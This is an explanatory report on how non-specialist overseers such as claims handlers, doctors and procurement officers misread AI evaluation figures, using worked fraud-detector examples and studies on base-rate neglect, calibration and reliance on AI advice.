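# How non-specialist overseers misread AI evaluation figures, and what improves their judgment

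## What overseers are shown and what the figures mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means making particular people responsible for watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, insurers, courts and city governments use systems that sort cases, estimate risks or write text, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight where mistakes could do serious harm. These overseers usually had no part in building the system, and they judge it by a few figures, such as an accuracy percentage in a vendor's brochure, a hallucination rate, or a probability beside a diagnosis. Each figure measures something narrow, and an overseer who reads the number correctly but thinks it measures something broader can approve a poor system or reject a good one.

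### Two jobs

An overseer is a person responsible for judging an AI system or its individual outputs, with the power to reject them. Some overseers judge a whole system from a report because they have to approve, buy or regulate it. Others judge its outputs one by one while it is in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose AI tool estimates the probability of bleeding in each head scan. A radiologist checks the tool's reading of one patient and overrides it if it looks wrong. A clinical safety officer watches trends across many patients, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups. The radiologist needs to know whether a particular reading is right, while the committee needs to know how often the tool is right and for which patients.

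Figures are supposed to spare overseers from checking everything by hand, which is rarely an option in either job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two student exercises with 41 answers each. Many went through the answers one at a time and found this ineffective and frustrating.

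Performance figures are useful only if the overseer can interpret them. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. Some of the cities had begun to ask vendors for performance figures but did not know what to do with the answers. One privacy specialist described asking for a system's R-squared value and then wondering, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" R-squared measures how much of the variation in a numerical outcome a model accounts for. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that the measure does not carry over simply to yes-or-no outcomes, and that the versions statisticians have devised for them have no intuitive interpretation. So if the system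 sorted cases into two groups, even an accurate answer would have been little help to her. Vendors also tested their products on their own private data, which made their figures hard to compare.

In this report, a non-specialist is someone without training in AI evaluation, which can include privacy specialists, doctors, judges and procurement officers. *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) uses "non-expert" more narrowly, for members of the public with little or no knowledge of computer science or machine learning, and counts doctors among the expert users. The wider definition is safer because knowing what a haemorrhage looks like helps a great deal with a single scan but much less with a table of error rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites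 research in which physicians confused one such rate with another.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 20 had tested lay users or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Faas and colleagues observe that in practice the person watching a running system is typically a subject-matter expert or someone trained to spot AI failures. Results from crowd workers may not hold for either group.

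### One detector and its four counts

Suppose an insurer buys an AI fraud detector and runs it on 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that really have the property sought, is 1%. The detector flags 90 of the fraudulent claims and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest claims and leaves the other 9,405 alone. A table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix, and it is a standard way in machine learning to show how well a classifier performs.

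| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent claims** | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| **Honest claims** | 495 false positives | 9,405 true negatives | 9,900 |

"Positive" means only that the detector flagged the claim, and "true" means only that it classified the claim correctly. Each of the usual headline figures is one part of this table divided by another.

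| Figure | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all claims classified correctly | (90 + 9,405) / 10,000 | 94.95% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of fraudulent claims that the detector flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of honest claims that it leaves unflagged | 9,405 / 9,900 | 95% |
| False positive rate | Share of honest claims that it wrongly flags | 495 / 9,900 | 5% |

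The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, so a report that gives both repeats the same information. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common fraud is. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an accuracy of 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 95% = 94.95%. Specificity gets 99% of the weight, so an insurer that chooses this detector for its accuracy is judging it almost entirely on how it handles honest claims, even though the insurer wants it to catch fraud.

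A detector that never flags anything shows the weakness most plainly. It misclassifies the 100 fraudulent claims and gets the other 9,900 right, so its accuracy is 99%. That is four percentage points higher than the working detector's accuracy, even though its sensitivity is zero. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, gives the opposite example: if 90% of the email reaching an inbox is spam, a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine message through. The further the base rate is from one half, the more accurate a system can be by giving every case the more common label.

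People who work in compliance can also misread "accuracy", because in data protection law it means the duty to keep personal data correct and up to date. The ICO therefore uses "statistical accuracy" for the share of answers that an AI system gets right. It also advises organisations that buy a system to test the vendor's claims about it.

A silent detector scores 0% on sensitivity and 100% on specificity, so reporting both figures reveals its failure. But neither figure tells a claims handler how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent, which is what the handler most needs to know. Sensitivity applies to claims already known to be fraudulent, and the handler does not know which those are. Van Calster and colleagues describe the two figures as looking back in time from the outcome. Positive predictive value, also called precision, looks forward from the flag and is the share of flagged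 cases that are real positives. It depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, and where fraud is rare it can be so low that most flags are wrong.

These figures also depend on a threshold that someone chooses. Many classifiers give each case a score and flag the cases that score above the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which they tested on 894 women. With the threshold at 10%, the model put 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours in the high-risk group and missed 20, so its sensitivity was about 95%. It also put 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours in that group, so its specificity was about 64%. A higher threshold would put fewer women with benign tumours in the high-risk group but miss more cancers.

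The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, and clinicians from several countries considered thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40% reasonable. Doctors and officials have more to contribute to this decision than engineers do. An overseer who sees only the resulting sensitivity and specificity will not know that anyone chose a threshold.

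The four counts also require someone to know the truth about every case. For tumours, surgery eventually reveals it. The ICO warns that for some tasks, such as deciding whether a social media post is offensive, there may be no truth to compare with, and a high score then shows agreement with whoever labelled the test data. Fraud cases do have a true answer, but an insurer that investigates only suspicious claims will record undetected fraud as honest claims, which makes its detector look more sensitive than it is.

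### Figures for generated text and for single outputs

A hallucination rate measures how often a language model, an AI that writes text, states falsehoods or things its source does not support. Definitions differ, so two published rates for the same model may measure different things. Buyers do not always ask for a rate. One employee told Johnson and colleagues that the employee's team had recently bought a chatbot service without considering hallucinations.

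A confidence score is a number or phrase attached to one output that indicates how likely that output is to be right, such as "92%" beside "probable haemorrhage". The radiologist uses it more than the committee does.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated detector marks 200 claims as 70% likely to be fraudulent, about 140 of them will be fraudulent. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. The ovarian model reliably separated malignant from benign tumours, but the women had 23% more malignancies than it predicted.

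### Measuring what people do with the advice

All the figures so far describe the AI system. When a person makes the final decision, the result also depends on when that person follows the system's advice. Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Counting how often people agree with the system doesn't reveal either. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of ten yes-or-no decisions on which the AI is right seven times. A person who follows it every time also gets seven right. A person who follows it seven times, an agreement rate of 70%, may get all ten right by overriding only the three errors, or just four right by accepting all three errors and overriding three correct recommendations.

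*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ratios to separate such cases. To calculate them, each person must answer twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

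Suppose a claims handler reviews 100 difficult claims picked from the insurer's files, decides on each, then sees the detector's verdict and decides again.

| Handler's first answer | Detector's advice | Claims | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |

The handler switched to correct advice in 12 of 20 cases, so relative AI reliance is 60%. The handler kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in 7 of 10 cases, so relative self-reliance is 70%. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Someone who always follows the detector would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it would score the reverse, so neither ratio means much alone. With the advice, the handler's correct answers rose from 74 to 83, while the detector alone would have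 been right in 84 cases.

The ratios leave out the 70 claims on which handler and detector agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether a person who already held the same view relied on the advice or on their own judgment. Their definition of over-reliance is therefore narrower than the ordinary one. By the ordinary definition, the handler accepted wrong advice in 9 of 16 cases (56%), including the six mistakes that handler and detector shared from the start. By the narrower definition, the handler did so in 3 of 10 (30%). Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the broader definition and ten the narrower one, so readers should check which cases an over-reliance rate is a share of.

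Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to correct advice 29.59% of the time and kept a correct answer against wrong advice 71.87% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the second number as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. That reading looks too generous, because these participants mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. They switched to wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice.

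A second group, who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI, did somewhat better. In this group 38.87% switched rightly, an improvement at the edge of statistical significance, and relative self-reliance was about the same, at 69.45%. Without help, people in both groups were right only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Results might differ on a task where people had some skill of their own.

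Outside the laboratory, both ratios are often impossible to calculate because, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, in many real workflows nobody records an independent judgment before the AI's recommendation arrives. If an insurer's handlers see the AI's flag as soon as they open a file, the insurer can count how often they overrule it and, after investigation, how often they were right to do so. But it cannot calculate either ratio, because it has no record of what the handlers would have decided by themselves.

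## How people interpret a stated accuracy figure

An overseer who reads "90% accurate" in a vendor's brochure already has some idea of how often such systems make mistakes and what error rate is acceptable. Whether the figure looks impressive or alarming depends partly on those expectations, the wording of the figure, the overseer's own experience with the system, and the seriousness of any mistakes they see.

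### Expectations before any figure

The most representative evidence on expectations comes from *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021), a survey of 3,086 people representative of Germany's adults. The first questions concerned the Schufa, an agency that scores the creditworthiness of people in Germany. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine 100 insolvent people, estimate how many the Schufa would mistakenly assess as solvent, and say how many such mistakes would be acceptable at most. They asked the same two questions about solvent people mistakenly assessed as insolvent.

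Respondents then answered similar questions about assessing whether an offender will reoffend, whether an applicant suits a job, and whether an insured person lives healthily. Half heard that computer programs made these assessments, and half heard that human experts did.

On average, people expected about 25% of the algorithms' decisions to be wrong but would accept only about 5% to 7%. The gap was between 14 and 21 percentage points for every task and both kinds of mistake. People expected about as many errors from human experts. A tool that gets 10 cases in 100 wrong therefore makes fewer errors than people expect, but more than they would accept.

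However, survey respondents could demand few errors without having to accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses, or go back to experts who make just as many mistakes. A procurement officer, by contrast, has to choose among the systems that exist.

According to the paper's title, people underestimate the errors these algorithms make. To check this, the researchers turned each person's two error estimates into an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a credit score, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a worse score than a randomly chosen person who pays. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Because the researchers had only two estimates from each person, they drew the curve as two straight lines, which makes the AUC the average of the sensitivity and specificity the person expects. Someone who expects 20 mistakes per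 100 people in each group gets an AUC of 0.80.

The researchers could find real values for two of the tools: Schufa's credit score and COMPAS, a program American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They counted an estimate as roughly right if it fell within about 0.05 of the real value.

| | Schufa credit score | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Real AUC | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Average estimate | 0.80 | 0.75 |
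| Overestimated accuracy | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| Roughly right | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| Underestimated accuracy | 33.0% | 24.9% |

The title fits COMPAS well. For the credit score, the average estimate was almost exactly right, and fewer than half of the respondents overestimated the accuracy. Only about a fifth of them came close, however. The people who guessed too low were further out than those who guessed too high, so their errors cancelled out in the average. The average estimates for the two tools differ by only 0.05, while the real values differ by 0.13. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that people may have one general expectation of algorithms, which would match the credit score's accuracy better than COMPAS's.

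The shape of real ROC curves is another reason to think the title is closer to the truth than the comparison of 0.80 with 0.81 implies. The comparison assumes a curve made of two straight lines, but real curves are usually rounded, and a rounded curve with an area of 0.81 never reaches the corner where those lines meet. If the scores of defaulters and payers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 means about 27 mistakes per 100 in each group at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. Respondents expected about 20, so on this assumption they underestimated the credit score's errors too. The 0.81 is also Schufa's own figure, whereas the value for COMPAS comes from independent studies.

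People who overestimated accuracy were more likely to have completed college than those who estimated it about right. The researchers suggest that educated people may have heard more exaggerated claims about AI. If so, the officials and professionals who oversee these systems may be more likely than the public to overestimate accuracy.

### The wording and weight of a percentage

A vendor can describe the same performance as "correct 80% of the time" or "incorrect 20% of the time". People often respond differently to the two descriptions even though they carry the same information, which psychologists call a framing effect.

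The size of the number matters as well as the wording. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risks, has a standard formula for how much a stated probability counts in a decision:

W(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and W(p) is its decision weight, meaning how much it counts in the choice. The number γ sets the shape of the curve. If γ is 1, every probability counts at face value. A γ somewhat below 1, such as 0.751, makes small probabilities count for more than their face value and large ones for less.

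People whose choices follow this curve act on a stated 90% roughly as they would on 81% if they took percentages at face value, and on a stated 10% as they would on about 16%. For 90%, the calculation is 0.9^0.751 / (0.9^0.751 + 0.1^0.751)^(1/0.751) = 0.924 / 1.137 ≈ 0.81. For 10%, the numerator is 0.1^0.751 and the denominator is the same, which gives 0.177 / 1.137 ≈ 0.16.

| Stated probability | Decision weight |
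|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% |

If the curve applies to accuracy figures, a rise from 90% to 100% adds 19 points of weight, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds only 7, so a claim of perfect accuracy would impress buyers far more than an equal improvement in a mediocre system. The weights for 80% and 20% add up to 96% instead of 100%, so a reader who weighs only the printed number would treat the same system slightly differently depending on whether the vendor prints 80% accuracy or 20% error. Prospect theory also uses different values of γ for gains and losses, and readers may see a percentage of correct answers as a gain and a percentage of errors as a loss.

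It is doubtful that the curve applies to accuracy figures. It describes choices between gambles, which differ from decisions such as whether to approve a fraud detector. The probability in a gamble is fixed and nobody has reason to doubt it, while an accuracy figure is an estimate, often from the seller. The player has only the probability to go on, but an overseer can usually look at the case as well. A player who makes a mistake also loses their own money, whereas an overseer's mistakes mostly harm patients, claimants or defendants.

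A decision weight also differs from a belief. Someone offered a 90% chance of winning €100 may be quite sure that the chance is 90% and still sell the gamble for €81, because they dislike the thought of ending up with nothing. The curve therefore doesn't show that people who read "90% accurate" think the system is right 81% of the time.

This distinction matters because some researchers want to build the curve into AI systems. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) treats the curve as a conversion from reported probabilities to perceived ones, and proposes applying its inverse to a model's probabilities before people see them. With a γ of 0.751, the system would display a real probability of 90% as about 96%. That might correct the decisions of people who give high probabilities too little weight. But it would misinform an overseer who takes the number literally, and anyone who later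 compared the displayed figures with the outcomes would find the system overconfident.

### Stated accuracy against experience

Experiments in which people use a model's advice come closer to an overseer's position. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three such experiments, run well before chatbots made AI advice common. The participants, all crowd workers, predicted whether one person at a real speed-dating event would want to see the other again. They read about the pair, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their own.

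In the first experiment, 1,994 people each made 40 of these predictions. Some received no accuracy figure for the model. Others were told that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model, so any difference in behaviour between the groups had to come from the stated figure. After 20 predictions, a screen showed each person their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

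Before that screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had read 60% or 70% or had seen no figure. Within each group the exact number made little difference, so a 70% label had much the same effect as no label. The label accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the screen, and about 1.4% after it. Paying some workers a ten-cent bonus for each correct prediction had no detectable effect on how much they followed the model.

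People who had read that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it more often after seeing it score only 80%. Yin and colleagues think this happened because people compared the model's performance with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had done as well as the model in the first half, so almost everyone saw that it had done better than they had. A doctor who is usually right might react differently to the same score.

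In the second experiment, 757 new workers read that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. The model then got 11 of the first 20 cases right (55%) for some workers and all 20 right for the rest. After a score of 55%, the stated accuracy no longer made a detectable difference to how much people followed the model. After a perfect score, people who had read 90% still followed it more than people who had read 60%.

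A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the workers who stopped believing the 90% label had good reason to. There was also good reason to stop believing the 60% label after a perfect result, since a model that is right 60% of the time would get all 20 right only about once in 27,000 attempts. Yet in these experiments, the 60% label kept discouraging people from relying on the model even after perfect results, while the 90% label lost its advantage after bad ones.

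The sizes of these effects are not comparable because the two halves of the experiment used different cases. In the third experiment, which had 1,042 participants and labels of 50% and 90%, the label still affected behaviour after participants saw a score of 55%. A large enough difference between labels apparently has some effect whatever people see afterwards.

These experiments measured trust by what people did and what they reported. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same dating task with 1,224 crowd workers and also asked, after every prediction, how likely the model was to be right. Among workers whose model then scored 55% in the first half, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised this estimate by only 2.7 percentage points, but raised the rate of switching to the model's answer by 5.5 points.

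On the gambling curve, going from 60% to 90% would add 27 points of weight, about ten times the change in the workers' beliefs. But a gambler has only the stated probability, while the workers also had a description of two people and an opinion about them. They also saw a confidence score beside each prediction, which probably drew their beliefs towards it. The small effect therefore does not prove that people ignore accuracy figures in general, but it does show that an average may count for little when someone is judging a particular case.

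Once the workers had seen the model's score on the first 20 cases, that score had about four times as much effect as the stated accuracy on how often they switched to the model's answer. Rechkemmer and Yin consider such heavy reliance on a few cases potentially irrational, but Yin and colleagues think it is probably desirable when the model is used on cases very different from those it was tested on.

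If the overseer's cases resemble the test cases, a score from 500 test cases deserves far more weight than a score from 20 of the overseer's own recent cases. A score on 20 cases can hardly distinguish a mediocre model from a very good one, because a model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will get anywhere from 13 to 19 right in about 95% of samples of that size. If the overseer's cases differ from the test cases, the 20 recent cases may be the only relevant evidence, and it makes sense to check more of them before deciding.

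### One serious mistake

Most overseers see individual mistakes, some far worse than others, and never see a summary screen like the one in these experiments. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the seriousness and timing of a single mistake affect trust when accuracy stays the same.

The study recruited 364 people online and asked them to imagine being either a military operator looking for threats or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each person saw 14 images with an AI's classification, said whether they agreed, and then learned the right answer. In most groups the AI made one mistake, a false alarm about something harmless, so it was right on 13 of 14 images (about 93%). The mistake was either serious or minor and came first, last or at a random point. Control groups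 saw no mistakes. Nobody received an accuracy figure beforehand. At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

| Average trust | Mistake first | Mistake last | Random point | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious mistake | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor mistake | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

A minor mistake had practically no effect on trust, whenever it occurred. Trust fell after a serious mistake, and one participant explained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The lowest trust rating followed a serious mistake on the last image.

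The evidence that a mistake's seriousness affects ratings is stronger than the evidence that its timing does. In the military scenario, people who saw a serious mistake last gave ratings 0.91 points lower than people who saw a minor mistake last, a clear difference. Freel and colleagues report no significant difference between a serious mistake at the end and the same kind at the beginning, the comparison that would isolate timing. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. The two control groups in the table saw no mistakes and still differed by 0.14, which suggests roughly how much these averages vary by chance. In the social media scenario, no comparison between groups was significant.

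Some of this is reasonable. Accuracy counts a false alarm over a cruise ship the same as one over a family photograph, although the first might start an attack. A person who trusts a system less after a serious mistake is using information that the accuracy figure leaves out. Trusting it less because the mistake came last would be harder to defend, unless the overseer had reason to think the system was getting worse.

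The study may also have made the seriousness of a mistake easier to notice than it is at work. In the published example, the screen that revealed the AI's mistake also described it as "very minor". A real moderator or operator would have to judge how serious the mistake was without that description.

### What the average leaves out

Accuracy also averages over different kinds of cases. The insurer's fraud detector misclassified 505 of 10,000 claims, so its accuracy was 94.95%. Suppose 9,000 of those claims arrived through an online form and 1,000 on paper, and the detector has trouble with scanned handwriting.

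| | Claims | Misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 9,000 | 255 | 97.2% |
| Paper | 1,000 | 250 | 75.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 505 | 94.95% |

The overall figure describes neither group, so a claims handler who relies on it will be too cautious with online claims and much too trusting with paper ones. With the breakdown, the handler could spend most of the checking time on paper claims, where one verdict in four is wrong. If the people who send paper claims also differ from other customers, for example by being older, relying on the average means overlooking unequal treatment as well as a technical weakness.

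The same example shows why a test score may not hold in use. Developers normally measure accuracy on held-out data, meaning cases they did not use to build the model. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but the score still describes only the kinds of case in the test. If the insurer takes over a competitor and 40% of its claims now arrive on paper, the detector's accuracy falls to 0.6 × 97.2% + 0.4 × 75% = 88.3%. The detector is the same, and the vendor's figure was correct at the time of the test.

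Cases can also change in ways that no breakdown covers. Fraudsters learn which claims get through, hospitals buy new scanners, and the base rate changes. The dating experiments show how much accuracy depends on the choice of cases. In the first experiment, the accuracy labels were true. Yin and colleagues had built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 held-out cases. They then picked 40 other cases on which all four models gave identical answers, so the best model was no more accurate than the worst on those cases.

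Yin and colleagues suggest that vendors describe the data behind an accuracy figure so that users can work out where the figure is likely to hold. The insurer would therefore first ask how many of the test claims were on paper, and then how many the detector got right.

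## Base-rate neglect: why an accurate detector can be wrong about most cases it flags

The insurer's fraud detector flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, but only 90 of the 585 claims it flags are fraudulent, a positive predictive value of 15.4%. A claims handler might wrongly expect from the first two rates that a flagged claim is fraudulent.

Most flagged claims are honest because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the honest claims is far more than 90% of the fraudulent ones. Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is overall when judging how likely it is in a particular case.

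### From error rates to predictive value

Because predictive value depends on the base rate, buyers have to work it out for their own claims. Suppose there are N claims, with a base rate of fraud b, and the detector has sensitivity s and false positive rate f. Then bN claims are fraudulent, and the detector flags s × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N claims are honest, and it flags f × (1 − b)N of those. Predictive value is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels out:

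PPV = (s × b) / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, which here is the flag. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues write it the same way in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, with "recall" for sensitivity. For the insurer, the theorem gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) = 15.4%, the same result as counting the flags.

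If only the base rate changes, 100,000 claims turn out like this:

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% | 94.95% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 94.995% |

Accuracy rises slightly down the table, while the flags become almost useless. If an insurer bought the detector on the recommendation of a company with ten times its fraud rate, the insurer's flags would be much less likely to be correct than that company's.

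The calculation is easier in odds. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as an honest one (90% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 18 whatever the base rate. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is a 15.4% chance of fraud, as before. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than one claim in 19 is fraudulent.

When fraud is rare, better sensitivity barely raises the detector's predictive value. At a 1% base rate, catching every fraudulent claim would raise it only to 16.8%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 64.5%. Yet a buyer comparing brochures would see that change as a rise in specificity from 95% to 99.5%, and could easily dismiss it as small.

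The detector is still useful for deciding which claims to investigate. Investigators would find 90 of the 100 frauds by reading only the 585 flagged files out of 10,000. But a flag alone is not a good reason to refuse a claim, since only 15.4% of flagged claims are fraudulent.

### The wrong answers people give

People who are asked for the predictive value tend to make one of a few mistakes, and most of these lead to a number far too high. For the fraud detector, the mistakes would produce these answers:

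| Mistake | Answer |
|---|---|
| Taking sensitivity for predictive value | 90% |
| Subtracting the false positive rate from sensitivity | 85% |
| Taking specificity for predictive value | 95% |
| Assuming that fraud and honesty are equally common | 94.7% |
| Giving the base rate itself | 1% |
| *Correct answer* | *15.4%* |

People who mistake sensitivity for predictive value confuse the chance that a fraudulent case is flagged with the chance that a flagged case is fraudulent. Mikhaylova and colleagues call this the inverse fallacy. They treat it as one of the two typical forms of base-rate neglect, the other being the assumption of equal chances. Someone who answers 1% makes the opposite mistake and ignores the detector.

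Doctors make these mistakes about medical tests. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, questioned 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals. They described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%, and asked how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease. The answer is about 2%, which 11 of the 60 gave. The most common answer, given by 27 people, was 95%. The question didn't give the test's sensitivity, so respondents had to assume it was close to perfect, but no sensitivity would bring the answer near 95%.

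Breast cancer screening is the best-known example. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, a woman with one positive result has about a 7% chance of having cancer. The physician David Eddy (1982) reported in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* that about 95 of 100 doctors given nearly identical figures put the chance at around 75%. Eddy's poll was informal, so the count is rough. In a 2006 study, none of the midwives tested correctly answered a question about screening for Down's syndrome, according to *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024).

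Laypeople make the same kind of mistake outside medicine. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1982) describes a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. A taxi causes an accident at night, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says it was blue. Such a witness would correctly call a blue taxi blue in 12% of cases and mistakenly call a green taxi blue in 17%, so the chance that the taxi really was blue is 12 / (12 + 17), or 41%. Several hundred people answered versions of this question, and their typical answer was 80%, the reliability of the witness.

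### Ignored or only underweighted

Some psychologists concluded from such answers that people ignore base rates altogether. An earlier experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), seemed to show this. They gave 171 people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a set of engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each person described was to be an engineer. One group read that the set held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other read the reverse. The first group's estimates averaged 50%, and the second group's averaged 55%. By Bayes' theorem, a sketch that justifies an estimate of 50% in the first group justifies about 84% in the second.

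A difference of five points is far too small, but it isn't zero. In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), Jonathan Koehler reviewed the literature and argued that people almost always give base rates some weight, and that how much depends on the task. The taxi problem supports this. When Tversky and Kahneman told people instead that the two companies had the same number of taxis but that green taxis caused 85% of accidents, the typical answer fell from 80% to 60%. The arithmetic was unchanged, but the base rate now looked like a reason the taxi might have been green.

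How people learn the numbers also matters. Sirota and colleagues describe two lines of research with contradictory results. People who see cases one after another and find out how each turned out often judge probabilities well, while people who read the same statistics in a written problem usually judge them badly. An overseer reading a vendor's report is like the people given a written problem. A claims handler who learns the outcome of every flagged claim should notice after a few hundred flags that most are false alarms, but many workplaces never tell handlers the outcomes.

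Koehler's case seems stronger, but partial neglect can be nearly as harmful as total neglect. If a handler gives the base rate half its proper weight, by using the square root of the odds, the odds of fraud before the flag seem to be about 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 18 gives a 64% chance of fraud, four times the true figure.

An overseer may reasonably give a base rate little or no weight when the evidence is nearly conclusive. von Felten and colleagues give the example of haemorrhagic fever, a symptom so specific to dengue that the rarity of dengue hardly matters. In the formula, a false positive rate close to zero brings the predictive value close to 100% at any ordinary base rate. An overseer may also discount a published base rate that describes the wrong group. If a colleague has already picked out a claim as suspicious, the 1% for all claims no longer applies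 to it. The same goes for a base rate that is wrong, as it would be if an insurer recorded undetected fraud as honest claims.

Some systems already account for the base rate in their output. If a detector reports a well-calibrated 15% chance of fraud, a handler who lowers that figure because fraud is rare counts the rarity twice. The handler should adjust the figure only if fraud is rarer or more common among the insurer's claims than in the data used to calibrate the detector.

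Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that over-reliance on AI is a form of base-rate neglect, in which users treat the system's advice as the whole answer and forget what was known before. They suggest asking users to estimate the probability of the outcome before they see the advice, then showing them how the two combine. Their account fits well when a system flags a rare event and gives no further information. It doesn't explain why users accept a mistaken verdict when both outcomes are equally common, because there is then no uneven base rate to neglect. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment.

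### When the AI gets the base rate wrong

An AI system's estimate of how common something is can be wrong, because the system learns from whatever mix of cases its developers collect. Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when laypeople take advice from such a system. They asked 46 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through the research-participant website Prolific, to diagnose fictitious patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever from ten symptoms that all three diseases can cause. The instructions described the cold as the most common human disease, influenza as common and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

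Each participant worked through 120 patients, 60 with each of two AI models, in random order. For every patient, they gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. One model was trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease. About nine in ten of the other model's training cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue far too readily. This unbalanced model scored 95.0% on its own training data but 73.2% on a test set with equal numbers of each disease. The balanced model scored 81.9% on the same test set. A buyer who saw only the 95.0% figure would have picked the worse model.

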